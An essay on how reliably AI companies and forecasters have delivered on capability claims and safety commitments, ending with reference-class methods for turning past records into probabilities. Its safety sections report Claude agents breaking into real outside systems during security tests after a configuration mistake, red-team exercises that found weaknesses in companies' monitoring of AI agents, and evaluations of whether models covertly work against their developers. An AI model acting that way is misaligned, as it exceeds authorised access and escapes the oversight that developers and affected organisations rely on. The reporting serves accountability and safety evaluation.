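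Lean can show that a proof is correct but not who deserves credit for it. In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Alpöge as saying that he guided the approach until Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". It is therefore true that an AI helped prove the hypothesis, but saying that it worked alone would overstate its role.

Biology has no equivalent of Lean, the software that checks mathematical proofs. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, which scientists use to edit genes. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did his doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, said a team there had already made essentially the same finding and shared its unpublished work with Claude. CNN's *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery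 is sparking controversy* (2026) reports that he did not allege deliberate copying, but thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested.

Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team could not see them. Two groups can find the same thing independently, so both accounts could be true. But a reader of the announcement could not tell whether the finding was new or how much Claude had done alone. In early October, nobody yet knew what the enzymes do. Outsiders could check the DNA sequences, but they could not settle the rest without the instructions that Anthropic's staff gave the agents.

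A demonstration can mislead even when the model produced every answer in it. In December 2023 Google released a video in which its new Gemini model seemed to watch a person drawing and talk about the picture as it took shape. Google had given Gemini still images and written prompts, then added the voice afterwards. It acknowledged in the video's description that it had cut the delays and shortened the answers. As a claim about what Gemini could do that day, the video is rated "in weaker form". It would have been a fairly good forecast, because about a year later Google let developers try a version that could hold a spoken conversation about live video.

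### Forecasts that were too slow

Outside forecasters have often made the opposite mistake. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, arranged for professional forecasters to predict how AI would score on several tests a year later. *AI Forecasting* (2022) reports the results. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI experts and superforecasters (people with excellent records on other questions) when AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best school-age mathematicians. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025) scores their predictions.

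| What forecasters predicted | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on competition mathematics problems, June 2022 | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| Best score on exam questions in 57 subjects, June 2022 | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Olympiad gold by the end of 2025, according to superforecasters | 2.3% chance | AI reached gold standard in July 2025 |
| Olympiad gold by the end of 2025, according to AI experts | 8.6% chance | AI reached gold standard in July 2025 |

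The Olympiad forecast was a single miss, which doesn't show poor calibration. The error on the mathematics scores is harder to excuse, because the forecasters were looking only a year ahead and the best model scored about four times as high as they expected. But they slightly overestimated how much AI would improve at recognising images altered to fool it.

Progress since then has been even faster. FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems that the research group Epoch AI maintains. When Epoch released the hardest part, Tier 4, in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of it. By September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6%, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). Epoch revised the problems in the meantime, but no plausible revision could account for most of the rise.

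METR's time horizons have also grown faster than their past trend predicted. They had been doubling about every seven months when the best model reached about an hour in March 2025. At that rate, the horizon would have grown about 7.2-fold in 20 months, to roughly seven hours in November 2026. Anthropic puts the starting point at an hour and a half, which would give eleven hours. METR's actual figure was up to 27 hours.

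The 27-fold rise is only approximate because the two figures being compared come from different tasks. The best models had become too capable for the old set, so METR had to write new, harder tasks. These also have answers that METR can check, unlike the work in many office jobs, and a 50% success rate is too low for work where a mistake is expensive.

In mid-2026 Anthropic forecast that AI could be able to do tasks that take a skilled person days by the end of that year. It based the forecast on the faster recent trend, in which the length of tasks AI can do doubles about every four months. METR's estimate of 27 hours makes the forecast look right, though the year isn't over yet.

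Executives' predictions of when AI would take over whole jobs were too early, and outside forecasters' predictions of when it would pass tests were too late. The same model can pass a test sooner than forecasters expected and still not take over a job by the date executives gave. Developers can train a model on millions of problems with known answers and see at once whether it has improved. But an engineer's job also includes deciding what to build, dealing with unclear requests and getting colleagues to approve the result, and companies need time to reorganise that work around AI.

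The delivery grades also leave out advances that nobody promised. None of the ten dated claims was about settling a famous mathematical problem, so the unit distance result and the Riemann proof do not improve any company's record of meeting deadlines. A forecaster who used that record to predict how fast AI would advance would have missed both.

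## AI companies' safety commitments

AI companies should find safety commitments easier to keep than capability claims, because a company can decide whether to test its next model before release but can't be sure what the model will be able to do. Safety commitments are harder for outsiders to check, because anyone can try a new model but few people can see how the company behaves.

### What counts as keeping a safety promise

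A company that promises to protect its models from theft might mean that it will publish a security policy, hire people to attack its systems, spend a tenth of its budget on security or prevent every theft. Anyone can read a policy and note its date. A scorer needs a report from the people hired to confirm that the attacks took place, and access to the company's accounts to confirm the spending. Prevention is the hardest to confirm, because a year without a known theft could mean that the defences worked, that nobody tried or that a thief left no trace.

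In their safety commitments, AI companies mostly promise to take certain actions, which doesn't guarantee a safe result. IBM sold Watson for Oncology without showing that it helped patients, and a company can likewise publish a safety policy that doesn't prevent any accidents.

Many safety promises are also conditional. Suppose ten companies promise to stop training any model that crosses a danger threshold. Eight never build such a model, so they keep their promise without doing anything. Of the remaining two, one stops training and the other rewrites its threshold instead. The delivery rate is 9 in 10 across all the companies, but only 1 in 2 among those whose models crossed the threshold.

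### The White House commitments

In July 2023 seven AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple signed in July 2024. They promised to attack their own models in search of dangerous behaviour (red-teaming), share information about risks, reward outsiders who report flaws, and protect model weights, the numbers learned in training that anyone with a copy can use to run the model. They also promised to label AI-made sound and images, report publicly on their models, research risks to society, and apply AI to problems such as climate change.

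Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. A company earned a point if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed that it had done what the indicator described. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 76%, and the whole team settled the rest. The companies' average score was 52%.

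| Signed | Scores | Average |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | OpenAI 83%, Anthropic 80%, Google 77%, Microsoft 73%, Amazon 67%, Meta 67%, Inflection 37% | 69% |
| September 2023 | IBM 53%, Nvidia 50%, Salesforce 50%, Cohere 43%, Adobe 37%, Palantir 37%, Scale AI 37%, Stability AI 37% | 43% |
| July 2024 | Apple 13% | 13% |

The group averages are calculated from the individual scores, which imply a slightly lower figure for the September group than the 44.6% Wang and colleagues give. They doubt that the July group did better because it had two more months to publish documents, since both groups had more than 15 months. They suggest that the commitments fit the July companies' business practices better. Some promises suited the September companies badly, because a company that mostly uses other companies' models has few model weights of its own to protect.

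Companies scored worst on protecting model weights, with an average of 17%. Eleven of the 16 got no points for it, and none got full marks. The second-lowest average, 34%, was for rewarding outsiders who report flaws. The highest, 92%, was for labelling AI-made content, but companies that made no sound or image models got those points automatically. The eight that did make such models averaged 84%.

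The scores measure what companies disclosed, but only one of the eight commitments required them to publish anything. A company could guard its weights well and still score zero because it kept its methods secret. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that it is fair to judge the companies on public evidence, because they made their promises in public and say they support transparency. Each company also controls its own score by choosing what to publish. At least one company earned each available point on security, so the others could probably disclose more without helping thieves.

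That is a good reason to ask companies for evidence, but a low score doesn't prove bad conduct. High scores rely on the companies' own accounts, so they don't prove good conduct either. The researchers also gave credit for a helpful step even when the company did something else that worked against it. Meta, for example, earned the child-protection point for its partnerships with child-safety groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting some abuse.

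Vague wording made the promises easier to keep. A year after the first companies signed, Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* reported that Google, Microsoft and Meta paid outsiders to find flaws, but not jailbreaks (prompts that get a model past its safeguards). Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher, thought such schemes arguably kept the companies' promise. Companies had also promised to test models before release. OpenAI did test GPT-4o, but it rushed its internal testing into one week, and a whistleblower said staff had planned the launch party before they knew whether the model was safe.

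The scores also can't show whether the commitments changed what the companies did. All 16 earned the point for reporting what their models can do, which they had good reason to advertise even without a commitment.

### Promises that can be graded individually

The table covers some of the best-known individual promises. Three of its rows concern a pledge companies made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. The companies promised to publish, before the next summit in February 2025, a framework setting out how they would assess severe risks and when those risks would be intolerable.

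| Company and date | Promise | Outcome | Delivery grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July 2023 | A fifth of the computing power it had secured, over four years, for its Superalignment team | The team reportedly never got it, and OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024 | Never delivered |
| OpenAI, May 2024 | Media Manager, a tool for keeping creative work out of AI training, by 2025 | OpenAI missed the date and appears not to have released the tool since | Never delivered |
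| Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, May 2024 | A safety framework by February 2025 | All three already had one | As stated |
| Amazon, G42, Meta and Microsoft, May 2024 | A safety framework by February 2025 | All four published one in time | As stated |
| xAI, May 2024 | A safety framework by February 2025 | A draft in February and a final version in August | Late |
| Google, July 2023 | Public reports on significant new models | A report on Gemini 2.5 Pro about three weeks after release | Late |
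| Anthropic, September 2023 | Stronger protections before it releases a model that needs them | In place for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 | As stated |
| Anthropic, September 2023 | A pause if safety measures fall behind its models | Anthropic dropped the promise in 2026 | Withdrawn after launch |

The table has 13 promises, counting each company separately, and the companies kept eight of them as stated. Seven of those eight were promises to publish a document, and three of the seven companies had already published theirs. These are well-known cases, not a random sample, so 8 in 13 isn't a base rate.

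OpenAI's Superalignment team was supposed to find ways to control superintelligence, AI far more capable than any person. OpenAI promised the team "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". About six people familiar with the team's work told Fortune (2024) that the team never received that much. Jan Leike, one of its two leaders, wrote when he resigned that the team had sometimes struggled for computing power.

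"Never delivered" is the better grade because the team no longer exists, although OpenAI could argue that the promise isn't due until the four years end in July 2027. In August 2024 Altman described the promise as at least 20% of computing resources for safety efforts across the whole company, which is broader because almost any work on making a product behave well could count. The original promise was smaller than it sounded, because it covered only the computing power OpenAI had secured by mid-2023. If OpenAI's total grew tenfold, 20% of the 2023 amount would be 2% of the new total. Outsiders can't check either version without OpenAI's internal records.

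Media Manager was easier to check because it was a product. OpenAI said the tool would let writers, artists and other creators identify their work and choose whether the company could train models on it. The deadline, "by 2025", most naturally means before the year began, but OpenAI appears to have missed it even if it meant the end of 2025.

METR's list of published safety policies includes all eight companies from the Seoul rows, but they are only some of the signatories. Sixteen companies signed in Seoul and a few joined later. Some, such as the French developer Mistral, appear to have missed the deadline altogether. xAI's February draft applied only to future models. The company said it would finish the framework within three months but took just over six, a slip ratio of about 2.1.

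Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published a short model card, a document describing a model's abilities and safety tests, in mid-April. Google said the March release was experimental. The White House text set no deadline for such reports, so a lenient scorer could rate Google's delivery "as stated". But members of the public were already using the model, and a safety report is most useful before people start using the model it covers.

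Anthropic's stronger protections are the best example in the table of a company keeping a promise to do more than produce a document. It tightened security and blocked some biological and chemical requests when it released Claude Opus 4, although it had not established that the model was dangerous enough to require these measures.

### When a revision is learning and when it is withdrawal

Companies often revise their safety policies, and sometimes they should. Tests from 2023 would reveal little about a more capable 2026 model, so a company that replaces them with harder ones is improving its policy. To judge a revision, a scorer can take a situation in which the old rule would have restrained the company and check whether the new rule restrains it as much. If the company keeps a test but no longer has to act on a bad result, it has withdrawn the promise.

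Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is the most debated case. The first version, from September 2023, said the company would pause training or delay releases if its models became too capable for its safety measures. Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode, objected that the third version abandons the unilateral commitment to slow down or stop when Anthropic can't give enough assurance about risk. Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility in a reply to him, and *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reprints that reply in full.

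Amodei also argued that Anthropic has more influence over safety at other AI companies if its own models are among the best. A company that stops alone may give up the lead to a less careful rival. He listed steps that had cost Anthropic money, such as supporting California's AI safety law and putting strict biological safeguards on its models. Mowshowitz agrees that these steps were costly.

Those are serious reasons, and the change may have been wise. But it still withdrew a commitment, because Anthropic can now continue in circumstances where its old policy would have required it to stop. The change also fits poorly with the Seoul pledge, in which companies said they would not develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below their own thresholds.

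Anthropic has added obligations too. In October 2025 it published *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, on the risk that its models would act against their developers' intentions. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) described the report as practice for possible future obligations. Risk reports are now a regular part of the policy. They give outsiders more to check than the 2023 policy did, but publishing a report on a danger restrains a company less than having to stop.

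OpenAI's April 2025 safety framework allows the company to relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, provided that OpenAI says so publicly and judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk. This is more honest than an unconditional promise that the company would abandon under pressure, and forecasters can account for it from the start. But it also means the least careful developer can lead others to loosen their requirements.

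The timing of a change is also useful evidence. In May 2025, about a week before Anthropic first applied its stronger security standard, it narrowed the insider threats that the standard had to cover. The narrower rule may have been more realistic, but when a company changes a rule just before having to meet it, outsiders have reason to suspect it did so for convenience.

A company that decides for itself whether a model has crossed a threshold can also avoid a restraint without changing any rule. In its November 2026 *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research.

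### What outside reviewers have found

In October, METR had reviewed another part of the same report, where Anthropic concluded that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (a model's tendency to pursue goals its developers did not intend) was low. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote that METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do such harm. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

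Why the risk is low matters more than the agreement that it is low. Safeguards may keep it low as models improve, but if it is low because the models' capability is limited, the reassurance weakens with each stronger model. METR also wasn't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk, so a later report that used the same methods to reach the same conclusion would be weaker evidence.

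The review drew only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Examples missing from the public version led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic could have blocked the review or removed parts of it but did neither.

Outside review has also led Anthropic to correct its work. METR (2026) found in May that part of the company's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR then wrote an updated review that took into account the changes it expected Anthropic to make.

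Preparing evidence for an outsider can also reveal problems. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude had broken into other organisations' real computer systems during security tests. It had found them by searching about 141,000 transcripts. Claude had been told that it was in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the internet. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), staff gathering transcripts for METR in August noticed a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

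Short visits by testers have also uncovered weaknesses. According to METR's list of its own work, one of its staff spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's systems for monitoring AI agents and found several new ones. A three-week exercise at OpenAI, with one person each from METR and Redwood Research, also found some. Before those exercises, either company could have truthfully said that it monitored its agents, and a scorer using public documents would have given it full marks.

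### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Amodei pledged that Anthropic would give a team of outside evaluators ongoing, "employee-like" access. The team would verify that the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess how it trains its models. Altman made a similar pledge for OpenAI on 12 September.

Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had begun giving six METR staff company computers, a place to work, and nearly the same access to internal tools as its own risk team (春夏冬, 2026, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*). Anthropic has no veto over what they publish. The pledge about access is therefore rated "as stated" after about a month.

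OpenAI chose four organisations in November, and each has a narrower task. The details come from Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) and the evaluators' announcements, Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

| Evaluator at OpenAI | Task |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Six people spend four months investigating whether models covertly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice |
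| METR | Looks for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful answers |
| Transluce | Spends six weeks checking how well OpenAI's own tests detect behaviour such as deception |
| Goodfire | Studies the inner workings of models, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers |

Mowshowitz welcomes the programme but argues that it falls short of Altman's pledge, because the evaluators see only what their task requires, rather than what an employee could see. He also compares Goodfire's role to contract work. "In weaker form" is a fair grade for the pledge so far, but OpenAI calls this a first phase, so a later one could improve it.

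The companies can still limit what the public learns. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but it can't ask for a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it another way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal affects its conclusions.

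METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is an early example of how much evidence a company can withhold without having a veto. METR could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers move faster. METR was allowed to describe the kinds of evidence it had to leave out, so readers know that the public case is incomplete. This is better than relying on Anthropic alone, but readers still have to trust METR's judgement where they can't check its reasoning.

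Amodei compared the arrangement to the supervisors that some regulators place inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison because Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it, whereas a bank can't dismiss its regulator. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would have to withdraw from an audit.

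METR's criticism of Anthropic's reports is evidence that METR can still reach unwelcome conclusions, but not of what would happen if it found something that threatened a major product. Access alone also won't change a company's decisions. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if evaluators have too few resources or if companies give their findings little weight.

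Ajeya Cotra, who studies AI risk, points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that companies don't yet make structured claims about safety that anyone can clearly confirm or refute. They publish test scores, but a model may score well only because it was trained to do well on the tests. An evaluator can check whether a company ran a test it promised to run, but can't determine whether a model is safe, even with full access, if there is no agreed way to measure safety.

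### Promises and proposals that are not yet due

On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI in general), according to *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). The voluntary accord covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). President Trump also plans a ten-person board to oversee AI safety, according to *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026).

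*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as telling companies to press ahead and police themselves. But the accord's audits are supposed to be independent, while the 2023 commitments created no way to monitor whether companies kept them. Wang and colleagues recommend that six months after signing such promises, companies publish what they did about each one. For the accord, that would be the end of March 2027.

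In November, Amodei, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, made proposals for controlling how fast AI advances. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) sets out Amodei's proposals, and The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) describes Altman and Brockman's. All of the proposals are "not yet due".

| Proposal | What would count as delivery |
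|---|---|
| Amodei: a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one | The company defines "much stronger" in advance, and outside evaluators confirm when the wait began and ended |
| Amodei: a law requiring risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, with government power to block risky training | Congress passes a law with those requirements and that power |
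| Altman and Brockman: companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability | Competing companies publish the same measurable limits |
| Altman and Brockman: adequate safeguards before a company passes each limit | Outsiders judge the safeguards against published criteria before the company goes further |

These are mostly proposals about what a group of companies or a government should do, so no single company can deliver them alone. If Congress passes nothing, Anthropic hasn't broken a promise. A scorer can still grade whether the company supports a bill that contains what Amodei described. The details of such a bill matter, because an earlier Anthropic draft that leaked would have overridden a good deal of state law, according to Mowshowitz. Anthropic could, however, adopt the waiting period on its own.

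Altman and Brockman also said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control. Nobody can test this claim until OpenAI believes it has to choose between the two, and OpenAI would probably know it faced that choice before anyone else did.

They suggest defining the limits by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of four means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely options, so lower is better. In Anthropic's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan offers to collaborate but warns that the measure is easy to game and misses much of what makes models capable. A company could stay within a perplexity limit and still make its model far more capable through reinforcement learning. A scorer would then have to record the limit as kept, even though the company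 had not slowed down.

None of the proposals has a firm deadline, so a scorer has to choose a cut-off now. The end of 2028 would allow two years for companies to negotiate and for Congress to act. Anthropic needs much less time to adopt its own waiting period, and the release of its next much stronger model would be a natural time to check whether it has done so.

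## Turning the record into a probability

A forecaster who uses past announcements has to know which of them the new one resembles. The table compares the cases on features that affect whether a product is delivered.

| Case | Main reason for delay or failure | Independent checking | Cost of a rare error | Approval or physical work | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary software and hardware | Optimistic schedules and competitive motives | Easy once the product is on sale | Usually low | Factories, for hardware | Mostly late, by weeks or months |
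| Noninvasive glucose monitors | No signal specific to glucose | Needs a trial against laboratory blood tests | Possible coma or death | Device approval to manage diabetes | Mostly never delivered |
| Theranos | A device that could run only a few tests, and fraud | Easy with access to the device, which outsiders lacked | Missed disease or needless treatment | Laboratory inspections, but little review of the tests | Withdrawn after launch |
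| Self-driving cars | Rare situations on the road | Takes millions of miles | Deaths | Vehicles, mapping and permits | Late at two of seven companies |
| Watson for Oncology | Training on doctors' preferences, not patients' outcomes | Needs a trial with patients | Harmful treatment | No trial before sale | In weaker form |
| AI capability claims | Jobs include more than tests measure | Easy for proofs, hard for whole jobs | Varies with the use | Little for software, clinical trials for drugs | Two of nine on time |
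| AI safety commitments | Cost, vague wording and rules that companies can rewrite | Hard without access to the company | Possibly catastrophic | None | Most documents published, several costlier promises missed or dropped |

### Why some products came late and others never came

Most of the software and hardware companies that were late already knew how to build what they had announced, so they needed only more time and money. Most developers of noninvasive glucose monitors had never shown that their signal came from glucose, and even with more time they didn't find a signal that did.

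A working core technology does not guarantee delivery either. Several companies had cars that could drive themselves most of the time, but Ford, Lyft and Uber stopped funding the work, while Google and Tesla continued for years after missing their dates. The makers of the Miito kettle had working prototypes when they ran out of money and partners. A forecaster should find out whether anyone has measured the core capability in a way that rules out luck, and whether the company can afford to take at least twice as long as it promised.

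Outside checks also seem to affect how an announced technology fails. IBM could sell Watson for Oncology without a trial, and the program reached hospitals fairly quickly but in a weaker form than announced. When a company has to satisfy a regulator before selling, the same weakness is more likely to cause a delay. Seven cases are too few to confirm this pattern.

### Reference class forecasting

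People naturally predict when a project will finish by listing the remaining tasks and adding up the time they need. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the management researcher Dan Lovallo called this the inside view in *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (1993). A forecaster who takes the outside view sets the details aside and starts from how similar projects turned out.

Kahneman once belonged to a team writing a school course on decision-making. Its members all expected to finish in 18 to 30 months. One of them knew of other teams that had set out to write new courses, and Kahneman asked him how they had fared. He recalled that about 40% had never finished and the rest had taken seven to ten years. Kahneman's team took eight years. The colleague had known about the other teams but had not used them in his own estimate.

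Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large construction projects, turned the outside view into a procedure called reference class forecasting. The forecaster chooses a class of past projects, finds the spread of their outcomes and decides where in that spread the new project belongs. In 2004 the British government adopted guidance based on his work. Railway planners had to add 40% to their cost estimate if they accepted a 50% chance of overspending, and 57% if they accepted only a 20% chance.

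Two studies provide some evidence that the method works. Batselier and Vanhoucke (2016) compared it with two common ways of forecasting the cost and duration of projects, and it was the most accurate for both. In a multi-year forecasting tournament on world events, Chang and colleagues (2016) randomly assigned some volunteers to a short course that taught them to look for comparable past cases. Their accuracy scores were 6% to 11% better than untrained volunteers' scores. But the course also taught other techniques, and neither study tested announcements of new technology. Records of finished construction projects are also much more complete than records of what companies have announced.

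### How accurate technology forecasts have been

Researchers have scored several sets of technology forecasts, most of them made by independent experts rather than companies with something to sell. Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, tested nine features of a forecast and found that only the method and the time horizon had a statistically significant effect on accuracy.

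*Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) gives the success rates from that study. Forecasts up to ten years ahead succeeded 38% to 39% of the time, and longer ones 14%. Most failed even by a generous standard, which counted a forecast as a success if the actual wait was within 30% of the predicted wait. For a company's promise, that would mean a slip ratio between 0.7 and 1.3, so a product promised in ten years could arrive after 13 and still count as a success.

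Fye and colleagues also found that events came early about as often as late. But only six of the 123 software products that Bayus and colleagues studied arrived earlier than the company had announced. So a forecaster can't assume that companies' dates are wrong in the same way as independent experts' dates.

Kott and Perconti got a far more favourable result from 81 forecasts made in the 1990s about military technology in 2020. Ten senior US Army scientists scored the forecasts from 0 for false to 1 for entirely true, and the average score was 0.76. Forecasts about sensing, communication and other information technology averaged 0.87, while those about weapons, vehicles and protection averaged 0.65.

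The scoring rules explain much of the gap between 0.76 and 14%. Kott and Perconti counted a technology as available if a tested prototype existed anywhere in the world, or if anyone was selling it or using it, even experimentally. They also accepted any arrival date up to 2020. If a forecaster in 1995 predicted a technology for 2020 and it arrived in 2005, Kott and Perconti would have counted the forecast as a success, while Fye and colleagues would have counted it as a failure because the technology arrived 15 years early.

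Some of their other choices made the score harder to interpret. They left out forecasts that were too vague to assess and treated "may be possible" as "will be available". They published in 2018, two years before the forecasts were due. They didn't count technologies that arrived but that no one in the sample had predicted, a limitation they acknowledge. Their 0.76 is best read as the success rate for claims that something will exist somewhere, and the probability should be lower for a promise that the public will be able to buy it.

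Older forecasts show a similar advantage for computing. In 1967, Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 innovations that they called very likely. *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (Albright, 2002) reported that a panel judged fewer than half of these forecasts good and timely. The figure was about 80% for computers and communication, according to Kott and Perconti. Albright suggested that those forecasts were easier because falling costs and rising power were already clear trends by 1967.

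Forecasts based on quantitative trends also seem to predict timing better than those based on expert opinion. Carie Mullins found this in a 2012 study for the US defence department, described by New Space Economy (2026).

Predictions about AI itself have a weaker record. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We’re Predicting AI*, collected 95 predictions of when AI would be roughly as capable as a person. The most common answer was 15 to 25 years after the prediction. They also concluded that experts' predictions were indistinguishable from those of other people. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, traced that conclusion to a spreadsheet error, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed, so it can't be relied on.

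Experts still contradicted one another widely, so most of them had to be wrong. Grace's research group, AI Impacts, considers AI predictions less reliable than many other predictions but still fairly informative. It also thinks they are biased towards early dates, because optimists are more likely to become AI experts and optimistic predictions are more likely to be published.

### From past cases to a probability

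A forecaster can turn this record into an estimate in five steps:

1. Write the claim precisely enough that two people would later agree on whether it came true.
2. Choose two or three reference classes before calculating their success rates.
3. Work out a starting rate for each class.
4. Adjust each rate for evidence about the new announcement.
5. Estimate the chance of delivery on time and the chance of delivery at all separately.

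In the third step, the raw share of successes misleads when the class is small. If none of 12 promises came true, the raw share is 0%, which would mean that the next one can't succeed. Laplace's rule, named after the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, avoids this. After *s* successes in *n* cases, it estimates the chance of another success as

(*s* + 1) ÷ (*n* + 2)

For 0 successes in 12, the rule gives 1 ÷ 14, or 7%. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 33 of 113 products were on time, which gives 34 ÷ 115, or 30%. The raw share is 29%. The rule makes little difference when there are many cases.

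The rule follows from an assumption that every success rate *p* between 0 and 1 is equally plausible before the forecaster sees any cases. Once *s* of *n* cases have succeeded, the plausibility of each *p* is proportional to *p*ˢ(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ˢ. The chance that the next case succeeds is the average of *p*, weighted by that plausibility:

∫ *p*ˢ⁺¹(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ˢ d*p* ÷ ∫ *p*ˢ(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ˢ d*p* = (*s* + 1) ÷ (*n* + 2)

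Both integrals run from 0 to 1. The starting assumption gives the first announcement of any kind a 50% chance of being delivered, which is generous when nobody has ever delivered that kind of technology. A forecaster who knows of a physical obstacle should start below 50%.

For the fourth step, it is easiest to work in odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. Suppose the starting rate is 29% and the company's product then passes an outside test. Suppose also that 80% of products that arrive on time would pass such a test at this stage, but only 20% of those that don't. The result is then four times likelier if the claim is true, so the forecaster multiplies the odds by four:

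- Starting odds: 0.29 ÷ 0.71 = 0.41
- New odds: 0.41 × 4 = 1.63
- New probability: 1.63 ÷ (1 + 1.63) = 62%

The factor of four is an illustration, since nobody has measured such factors for technology announcements. A forecaster has to judge how often companies that later fail would produce the same evidence. If 90% of successful companies and 75% of unsuccessful ones could stage a polished demonstration, the factor is only 1.2, and the probability rises from 29% to 33%. Two news stories about the same demonstration are one piece of evidence.

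The probability that a product arrives close to its deadline can be much lower than the probability that it arrives by some later date. Of the 114 Kickstarter hardware campaigns that Jensen and Özkil checked at least two years after funding, 36 had delivered no more than three months late and 69 had delivered by the time of the check. Laplace's rule converts these counts to probabilities of 32% and 60%. A customer who needs the product by a certain date should use the lower figure.

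### OpenAI's automated researcher by March 2028

In October 2025 OpenAI set itself the goal of a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028. The wording has since become more modest. Altman and Pachocki wrote in June 2026 that by then AI might be doing a substantial part of the company's research alongside its staff, as reported in 新智元's *奥特曼押注2028* (2026). In September OpenAI described the goal as a researcher that works "under human supervision". A forecaster has to choose a reading before estimating anything. There are at least three:

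- **Shared work:** AI does a substantial part of OpenAI's research, by OpenAI's own measurements.
- **Whole projects:** under supervision, AI takes an open-ended research question through to a result that outside experts would accept.
- **Full replacement:** AI also decides what to study, and research continues at the same standard without human researchers.

One suitable reference class is the five graded claims since 2023 that AI would match people or take over skilled work by a given date. These are Musk's forecast about intelligence, Zuckerberg's about an engineer, Amodei's two about code, and OpenAI's about a research intern. Only the intern arrived as stated. Adding one success and one failure to that record gives a starting rate of 2 ÷ 7, or 29%.

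The other class contains the seven companies that promised self-driving cars. Those promises were also about a machine doing a whole job, including the unusual situations. None of the seven delivered any promise in the table as stated, which gives 1 ÷ 9, or 11%.

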